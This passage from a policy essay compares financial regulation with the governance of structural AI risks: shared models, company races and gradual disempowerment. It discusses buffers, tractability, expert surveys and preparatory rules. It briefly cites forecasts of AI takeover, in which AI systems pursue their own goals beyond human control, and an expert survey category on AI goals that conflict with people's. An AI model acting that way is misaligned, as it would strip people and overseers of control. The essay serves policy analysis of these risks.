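Nagaraj and Lee also note that monitors can stop an act if it takes longer to become final than the monitors need to detect it and react. Banks and exchanges use settlement delays and confirmation steps for this purpose. Nagaraj and Lee count such a delay as prevention, because somebody has to build it into the system beforehand. The model is therefore better read as an argument for delays and for limits on what agents can do than as proof that monitoring is useless.

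A race can end in an irreversible act, because a developer can't recall a model it has published for anyone to download. A mandatory wait between finishing a model and releasing it would give outsiders time to find problems, and a rule that binds every company would hurt each of them less than delaying alone. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all called for strict limits on the same day. Public pleas commit the companies to little, but they fit the idea that each would slow down if its rivals had to.

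The impossibility result does not apply to gradual disempowerment, which is not instantaneous. Gradual disempowerment resembles the slow drift, except that the monitors' measurements may not register the change, a case the model also covers. If a coding agent's monitors count how many files it deletes but not which ones, no number of monitors will ever notice it switching from scratch files to vital ones at the same rate. Counts of the decisions that people formally approve have the same blind spot, so a loss of influence could take decades and still be complete before anyone reacted.

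### Unit, buffer and rescuer in the three cases

Nagaraj and Lee explain why bank capital has no direct equivalent in AI. Capital and the losses it covers are both money, so the same pound can cover a loss on a mortgage or on a trade. Money paid later can also make good a monetary loss. AI has no direct equivalent of either property, and Mehta finds that it also lacks a rescuer. That leaves three gaps to judge by the closure and function tests in each of the three cases.

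| | Shared models | Races | Gradual disempowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common unit | Degree | Degree among companies under one government, unsettled between states | Unsettled |
| Buffer that absorbs losses | Degree, except for irreversible harm | Degree for lost time, kind for irreversible harm | Mostly kind |
| Rescue after failure | Degree | Degree for a failing company, kind for a model already released | Kind if the loss is general |

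AI can harm people in ways that share no common unit, such as a leaked medical record and a wrongly rejected loan. Nagaraj and Lee warn that a fixed exchange rate between them only hides a value judgment inside a number. But governments routinely make such judgments. US agencies value preventing one expected death at more than $10 million when they weigh the costs of a safety rule. This works tolerably well because officials can at least count deaths. They could also count how many institutions depend on one model and how often two models make the same mistake, so a limit on shared models doesn't need a common unit of harm. Weighted testing hours could serve as the unit for companies in a race, but states would first have to agree on what to count. It is still unknown whether any measure of human influence would track the harm.

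**Buffer.** Money can cover much of the harm from shared models. For example, a lender can compensate applicants its model wrongly rejected. Cecchetti and colleagues suggest requiring AI providers to have a financial stake in the outcome, much as investors expect hedge fund managers to invest their own money in their funds. The law would first have to specify who is responsible when an AI contributes to harm. Insurers might then sell protection against AI failures, but Cecchetti and colleagues warn that this risk could become large and concentrated outside the traditional financial system. AIG's sales of protection on mortgage securities before 2008 are a precedent.

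Time is the scarce resource in a race. A company that must leave several spare weeks before each release can use them if a test turns up something alarming. In that limited sense it has a buffer, though neither money nor time helps once the harm is irreversible.

If AI takes people's jobs, a public fund could also replace some of what they lose by paying them an income, which they could spend to keep some say in what the economy produces. But the payments would depend on a state that no longer needed their taxes or labor, a dependence that worries Kulveit and colleagues. A bank's capital protects depositors because the law gives them a claim that shareholders can't cancel. A fund would protect people only as long as they could enforce their claim on it.

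**Rescue.** Rescuing a company is different from rescuing the people it has harmed. Jeff Schmid, president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City, has asked whether the AI sector is becoming too big to fail (Stanciuc, 2026, *A Fed official is asking whether AI is becoming 'too big to fail'*). If a large AI company ran out of money, governments could keep it running much as they kept banks running in 2008. That would protect its investors and customers from its bankruptcy but would do nothing about a harmful model it had released.

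A lender of last resort works because a solvent bank lacks only time and cash, which a central bank can supply. The equivalent for a shared AI model is a working replacement. A government could arrange emergency access to another provider or keep an older version ready to run. Recovery could still be slow. CrowdStrike withdrew its faulty update in less than an hour and a half, but technicians had to repair many of the crashed computers by hand. Better preparation would have shortened that outage, so finance's advantage here is one of degree.

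If human influence declines everywhere, no such rescuer is in sight. A central bank can save others in a run because it can create money and does not depend on depositors. The obvious rescuers of a society that has lost control of its institutions are its government, courts and voters, but these are the same institutions it has lost control of. If the loss were confined to one industry or country, others could still intervene. The gap between finance and AI is therefore one of kind, rather than degree, only when the loss is general.

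### Whether fallback capacity could do the same job

A skeptic can reply that this classification takes capital too literally. Brunnermeier and Landau (2026), in *The next financial crisis could spiral into mutual destruction*, argue that shocks are inevitable and that a crisis does damage mainly through the response to it. If so, a society needs to be able to recover, whether or not it does so with money. A hospital can keep enough trained staff to work without its AI system. It builds this reserve in normal times, pays for it while it sits idle and uses it when the system fails. This closely matches how the countercyclical buffer works, so fallback capacity passes the function test for shared models.

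This kind of reserve is less flexible than capital. A pound of capital can cover any kind of loss, but a hospital's spare staff can't process a bank's loans, so each industry has to build its own reserve. It may also not help when AI agents react to one another. Nagaraj and Lee show that agents that copy each other more under stress can fail together even if they run on different models, in which case a second supplier would not be enough.

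Fallback capacity that depends on human skill can also shrink through disuse, whereas a bank's capital does not. Meng and Chen (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk*, model a financial market in which investors who rely on AI gradually lose their own skill at judging prices. Suppose investors switch to AI once competitive pressure reaches 10 on some scale. If the pressure later falls to 8, they keep using AI because their own judgment has worsened. The pressure might have to fall to 5 before they switched back.

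Meng and Chen also use the holdings of almost 11,000 investment managers between 2013 and 2024 to estimate that shared AI signals make extreme losses 18% to 54% larger. This evidence is indirect, because they infer how widely managers use AI from how similar the managers' portfolios have become. The argument about lost skill comes from theory and from research on how people forget what they don't practice. It is plausible enough to suggest that firms should regularly run critical work without their main AI system, a rule that banking never needed. A stress test could include a day of working this way.

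The same reply partly applies to gradual disempowerment. A society could make sure it still has officials, judges and engineers who can draft budgets, decide cases and run power grids without AI. That would make a partial loss of human influence easier to reverse. The protected budgets that Sahoo proposes for long-term institutions would work similarly.

But the danger this reserve is meant to cover could also erode it. Competition would push firms and agencies to cut idle staff, and people with less political influence would find it harder to stop them. A bank that uses up its capital can raise more from investors who did not share its losses, and a supervisor can order it to do so. A society that let its reserve of skill and authority run down would have to rebuild it with whatever influence its people had left.

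## What the comparison implies for tractability

Sorting the gaps between finance and AI into differences of degree and of kind shows which of finance's tools could work for AI. It doesn't show how much of the problem an extra dollar would solve, because that also depends on what regulators could do instead and whether they would finish before the harm occurs.

### What tractability measures

Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out where money and effort do the most good. Its writers often judge a cause by its importance, neglectedness and tractability. Importance is the good that solving the whole problem would do. Neglectedness is high when few resources go to the problem, so that an extra dollar is a large proportional increase. Tractability is how much of the problem such an increase solves:

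tractability = share of the problem solved ÷ proportional increase in resources

Suppose the world spends $100 million a year on structural AI risk, and another $10 million would solve 1% of the problem. Tractability is the share of the problem solved divided by the proportional increase in spending, so here it is 1% divided by 10%, or 0.1. Now suppose bank regulation costs $10 billion a year and has a tractability of 0.5. Another $10 million increases spending by only 0.1%, which solves 0.05% of that problem. In this invented example, bank regulation is five times more tractable, yet the same $10 million solves a share of the AI problem 20 times as large. Someone could therefore accept that finance has all of its supposed regulatory advantages and still spend the next dollar on structural AI risk.

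Many of these writers assume that each doubling of resources solves about the same share of a problem. If a doubling solves 10% of a typical problem, it solves 1% of one that is ten times less tractable. Solving 10% of the harder problem would then take ten doublings, or about a thousand times the resources. Few solvable problems are that hard, so on this reasoning structural AI risk is unlikely to be hundreds of times less tractable than banking.

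The assumption is only a starting guess, and it fails for some problems. The first million dollars spent on a vaccine protects nobody if developing and delivering it costs billions. Extra effort may also achieve almost nothing when nobody has a plan. In a 1986 talk, the mathematician Richard Hamming said that nobody at Bell Labs had worked on time travel or antigravity because nobody had an "attack" on them. Gradual disempowerment looks a little like this, since Kulveit and colleagues say that no one has a concrete plausible plan for stopping it. But their claim is about the whole process, and a rule that keeps human judges on certain cases is a plan for part of it.

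Even if finance and structural AI risk differ only in degree, that difference can still be enough to make regulators fail. When the G20 governments asked for better financial data in 2009, money or new laws could have removed almost every obstacle, but seventeen years later authorities still disagree about what counts as private credit.

A difference in kind between finance and AI lowers the tractability of the whole problem only to the extent that the substitutes for the missing financial tool are worse. No fund can repair an irreversible harm, so nothing like a bank's capital could cover the worst damage from a model that anyone can download. But if a compulsory wait before release caught most dangerous models, regulators might have little need for an equivalent of capital. Similarly, more money for a rule that tightens when human influence falls would achieve nothing until somebody can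 measure that influence, but the same money could train officials to work without AI.

### Time available and time needed

The formula leaves out timing, but a tool that arrives after the harm cannot prevent it. Suppose a tool would remove 20% of a risk but takes ten years to build, with a 40% chance of being ready before the harm occurs. The expected risk reduction is 8%. If more money cuts the work to five years and raises that chance to 70%, the same tool has an expected risk reduction of 14%.

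If finance is a guide, tools for managing structural AI risk could take decades to develop. The Basel Committee adopted the countercyclical buffer 31 years after the word "macroprudential" came up at one of its meetings, and banks did not have to meet the requirement in full until 2019. At the same pace, counting from Zwetsloot and Dafoe's 2019 article, tools for structural AI risk would arrive in about 2050. But for much of those 31 years hardly anyone was working on the idea, and once the G20 asked for new tools, the committee wrote the rule in less than two years. The delay was mostly political, and more research would have done little to shorten it.

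Some AI rules have moved faster. California's governor vetoed a broad AI safety bill in September 2024, and a narrower reporting law took effect 15 months later.

Forecasters disagree about how much time there is. In November 2026 Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had just joined the board of OpenAI's foundation, opened a lecture in Toronto by claiming that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years" (Wells, 2026, *Driverless*). By takeover he meant that AI systems would pursue goals and make the decisions, and that even the US president could not stop them. He put the risk for the next year at about 10% (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*), and the three-year risk at close to 50% if AI companies take no proactive steps (EconoTimes, 2026, *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%*). In a podcast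 debate later that month, the researcher Ege Erdil gave a median estimate of 2040 for full automation, and a chance of about 20% that a rapid burst of AI progress would produce systems better than any human expert before 2029.

These are informed guesses about different events, so they imply different deadlines. The takeover Christiano forecasts would be sudden, and it is most relevant to races, in which companies release or build systems they cannot control. Full automation is closer to the society that worries Kulveit and colleagues, one that no longer needs people's work, although people could start to lose influence well before then. Neither forecast matters much for shared models, because banks and other firms already depend on them.

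A rule written as quickly as in 2009 and 2010 would be ready within three years, though companies might not yet have to follow it. If a rule took as long from first mention to adoption as the buffer did, counting from 2019, it would be adopted about ten years after even Erdil's median.

The time available can also be extended. Patel (2026) reports in *Paul Christiano* that Christiano wants AI companies to stop improving their algorithms until they can protect their models and research from theft. A pause would give every slower tool a better chance of being ready in time, though it would not itself measure reliance on a shared model or restore lost influence. Progress on races therefore makes the other two cases more tractable. A pause is hard to arrange, however, because each company would want its rivals to pause as well.

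### What 272 experts expected from mitigation

The best available evidence on how far effort might reduce these risks is a survey. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and then revise their own. They recruited 272 AI experts from 37 countries, and 214 finished all three rounds between September and November 2025. The survey covered 24 risks, but experts rated only those they knew about, so each risk had between 34 and 163 raters.

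For each risk, an expert spread 100 percentage points over five levels of harm, from negligible (1) to catastrophic (5), for the five years to 2030. Catastrophic meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. The experts did this once assuming no new safeguards, and again assuming that governments and organizations make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts".

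With mitigation, average severity fell for every risk, by 0.36 to 0.53 points. The median fall was 0.44, less than half a step on the scale, but the steps are large. For instance, "substantial" financial losses run from $1 million to $100 million, and "severe" ones from $100 million to $10 billion.

The falls in severity were so alike that they hardly separate one risk from another. The estimated chances of catastrophe differ more. For seven risks, the paper or PPC Land's *How AI could damage the planet and break society before 2030* gives enough figures to compare the two scenarios:

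| Risk | Chance of catastrophe with no new safeguards | With pragmatic mitigation | Share of the chance removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive dynamics (racing) | 16.6% | 7% | 58% |
| AI pursuing goals that conflict with people's | about 17% | 9% | 47% |
| False information | 12.8% | 7% | 45% |
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% | 44% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% | 43% |
| Power centralization | 18% | 11% | 39% |
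| Environmental harm | 17% | 12% | 29% |

Environmental harm fell least of the seven, both as a share and in percentage points. Power centralization fell second least as a share and nearly so in percentage points, dropping seven points against about six for false information. Inequality and unemployment also stayed above 10%, at 11%. Power centralization and unemployment are the closest of the 24 categories to gradual disempowerment, apart from a category for the loss of human agency. One expert said power centralization is hard to reduce because the companies building AI are often the best placed to capture its benefits. MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a summary by the same team, suggests that such problems may need competition policy and labor protections as well as safeguards on the models.

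Saeri and colleagues warn against reading the falls in the last column, where races rank first, as a measure of tractability. A larger fall may mean that experts think a risk responds better to effort, but it may also mean that mitigation is already under way or that the risk started higher and had more room to fall. The study cannot distinguish between these explanations. Comparing shares removed instead of points partly corrects for different starting levels, but does not address the other explanations.

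The study also measured only half of the formula, leaving out the extra resources. Saeri and colleagues left "pragmatic" undefined to avoid anchoring the experts on a number, so we don't know how much extra money or effort each expert had in mind. Without that information, we can't tell whether a fall of 58% would be cheap or ruinously expensive.

The result for racing has a further weakness, because the second scenario assumes that companies and governments make reasonable efforts, and racing happens because they do not. An expert who accepts the scenario has assumed away much of the difficulty, so the large fall may show only that racing would be less dangerous if the racers behaved sensibly.

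The survey provides even less evidence about gradual disempowerment. Five years is a short period for a loss that could take decades, and Saeri and colleagues concede that security disasters may be easier to picture on their scale than slow social change. The experts were also AI risk specialists, not proven forecasters, and people who agree to answer such surveys may be more worried than their colleagues. The study has no category for shared models, and the closest is multi-agent risks, which include failures that cascade from one AI system to another.

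The survey supports only a modest conclusion. People who study these risks thought that reasonable effort could reduce each of the 24, but that each would still carry at least a 5% chance of catastrophe.

### What finance suggests doing before a crisis

Regulators could write the buffer rules quickly because they already had a definition of capital, data on lending, a worked-out idea of how the buffer would operate, and legal power over banks. AI governance has partial counterparts to all four, and governments could develop them before anything goes badly wrong.

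Agreeing on shared definitions is the easiest step. Authorities that monitor AI in finance do not yet agree on what counts as AI, so their survey results cannot be combined. A firm might count as reliant on a model if it could not do a given job within a week of the model failing. With that definition, regulators could compare reliance at a bank with reliance at a hospital. For races between companies, the useful term to define is a serious cut in testing.

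A risk is also easier to address when people agree on how the harm would happen. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) breaks each risk into a hazard, an event and a consequence, and maps the steps between them to show where to intervene. For a biological weapon, the hazard is a model with the relevant knowledge, the event is the release of the agent, and the consequence is mass injury. The same approach would suit a credit model shared by many lenders. The hazard is their reliance on it, the event is an update that makes it misjudge applicants, and the consequence is that sound borrowers lose credit from all of those lenders at once. The approach suits gradual disempowerment less well because it may have no event, although Chin includes gradual loss of control among the paper's six risks.

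The case for starting early is strongest for reporting duties, because some records cannot be created later. Economists could test the credit gap on credit figures from calm years, but Anthropic's researchers lacked the old conversations they needed to look for a trend.

For shared models, the records worth starting now are lists of which institutions depend on which model. For races, they are testing hours and release dates, including those for releases that went well. The argument for starting now also applies to gradual disempowerment, even though nobody knows which figures would track it. A government could record today how many of its decisions people make without AI, how long people take to decide and how often they overrule an AI recommendation. If researchers later found a good measure of influence, they would need figures from before the change for comparison. Keeping several rough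 series takes few resources, though most may prove useless.

The BIS's work before 2008 is the precedent for designing tools in advance. Before any AI provider fails, regulators could write a limit on how much a bank may rely on one provider and rehearse switching to a second. They could also draft a mandatory delay before AI systems are released, to take effect only when rival companies or governments accept the same terms. Until then, the draft would not cause anyone to lose a competitive lead.

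Designs for use between states are harder to keep ready. The United States and the Soviet Union did not limit their missile defenses until 1972, 27 years after the first nuclear weapons. Fujimoto and Benz point out that New START, which capped American and Russian warheads, expired in February 2026. They suggest that it may be too early for AI arms control because governments are still working out their own military AI policies, and that information exchanges should come first.

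The last item is legal power held in reserve. A government that has to pass a law during an emergency loses time and may overreach. It could instead pass a law beforehand that lets an authority demand AI companies' customer lists and testing records, and order emergency access to another provider, under specified conditions. This would help with shared models and with races between companies under one government.

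A reserve power can fall into disuse, as the US Financial Stability Oversight Council's power to designate nonbanks has. Such a power is even weaker against gradual disempowerment, because the officials who would have to use it might be among those who had lost influence.

### The case against preparing

A critic could say that much of this effort would be wasted or even harmful. Definitions written before anyone understands a danger tend to fix on whatever is easy to count, and the rule then stays in force after its reasons no longer apply, as happened with the American export thresholds for "high-performance computers" in the 1990s. A ratio borrowed from banking can make people trust companies more than they should. Where nobody has defined the quantity at all, as with human influence, the critic would say that hiring more people to measure it would achieve little. And if Christiano is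 right about the next three years, people who spend them harmonizing questionnaires are neglecting work that might prevent a takeover.

The point about borrowed ratios is a good reason not to publish a single score for human influence or tie penalties to one. It does not count against keeping records, training staff or writing down who may demand what from whom, because none of these requires a defined quantity. Legislators can also attach an expiry date to a definition, so that a bad one lapses unless they decide to renew it.

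Hiring more people to measure an undefined risk is pointless, but someone has to define it. Economists had no agreed measure of systemic risk when the BIS started work on it. Research on which indicators track a loss of human influence might fail, and a small program would be a cheap way to find that out early.

The argument from short deadlines is harder to answer. Groundwork that takes ten years is useless if only three remain, so the case for it rests entirely on scenarios with more time. Erdil's median would leave well over a decade, and anyone who gives that forecast substantial weight has reason to fund slow work as well as urgent work. The two kinds of work also compete less than the critic supposes. The supervisors who would map banks' reliance on a model are seldom the people who could secure an AI company's research against theft. Where the two kinds of work do compete, especially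 for legislators' attention, a waiting period before release and access to testing records should come first, because they could matter within three years and would still be useful in 2040.

Preparing rules for use after a crisis also assumes that a crisis will come, which suits some of the risks better than others. Finance's shelved ideas were valuable because a crisis sent officials looking for them. An outage of a widely used model or a near miss in a race could do the same. Gradual disempowerment may never produce such a moment, so rules prepared for it might never be adopted. If rules that reserve certain decisions for people are worth having, governments would have to adopt them while nothing seems wrong, as Spain and Hong Kong did with their limits on banks.
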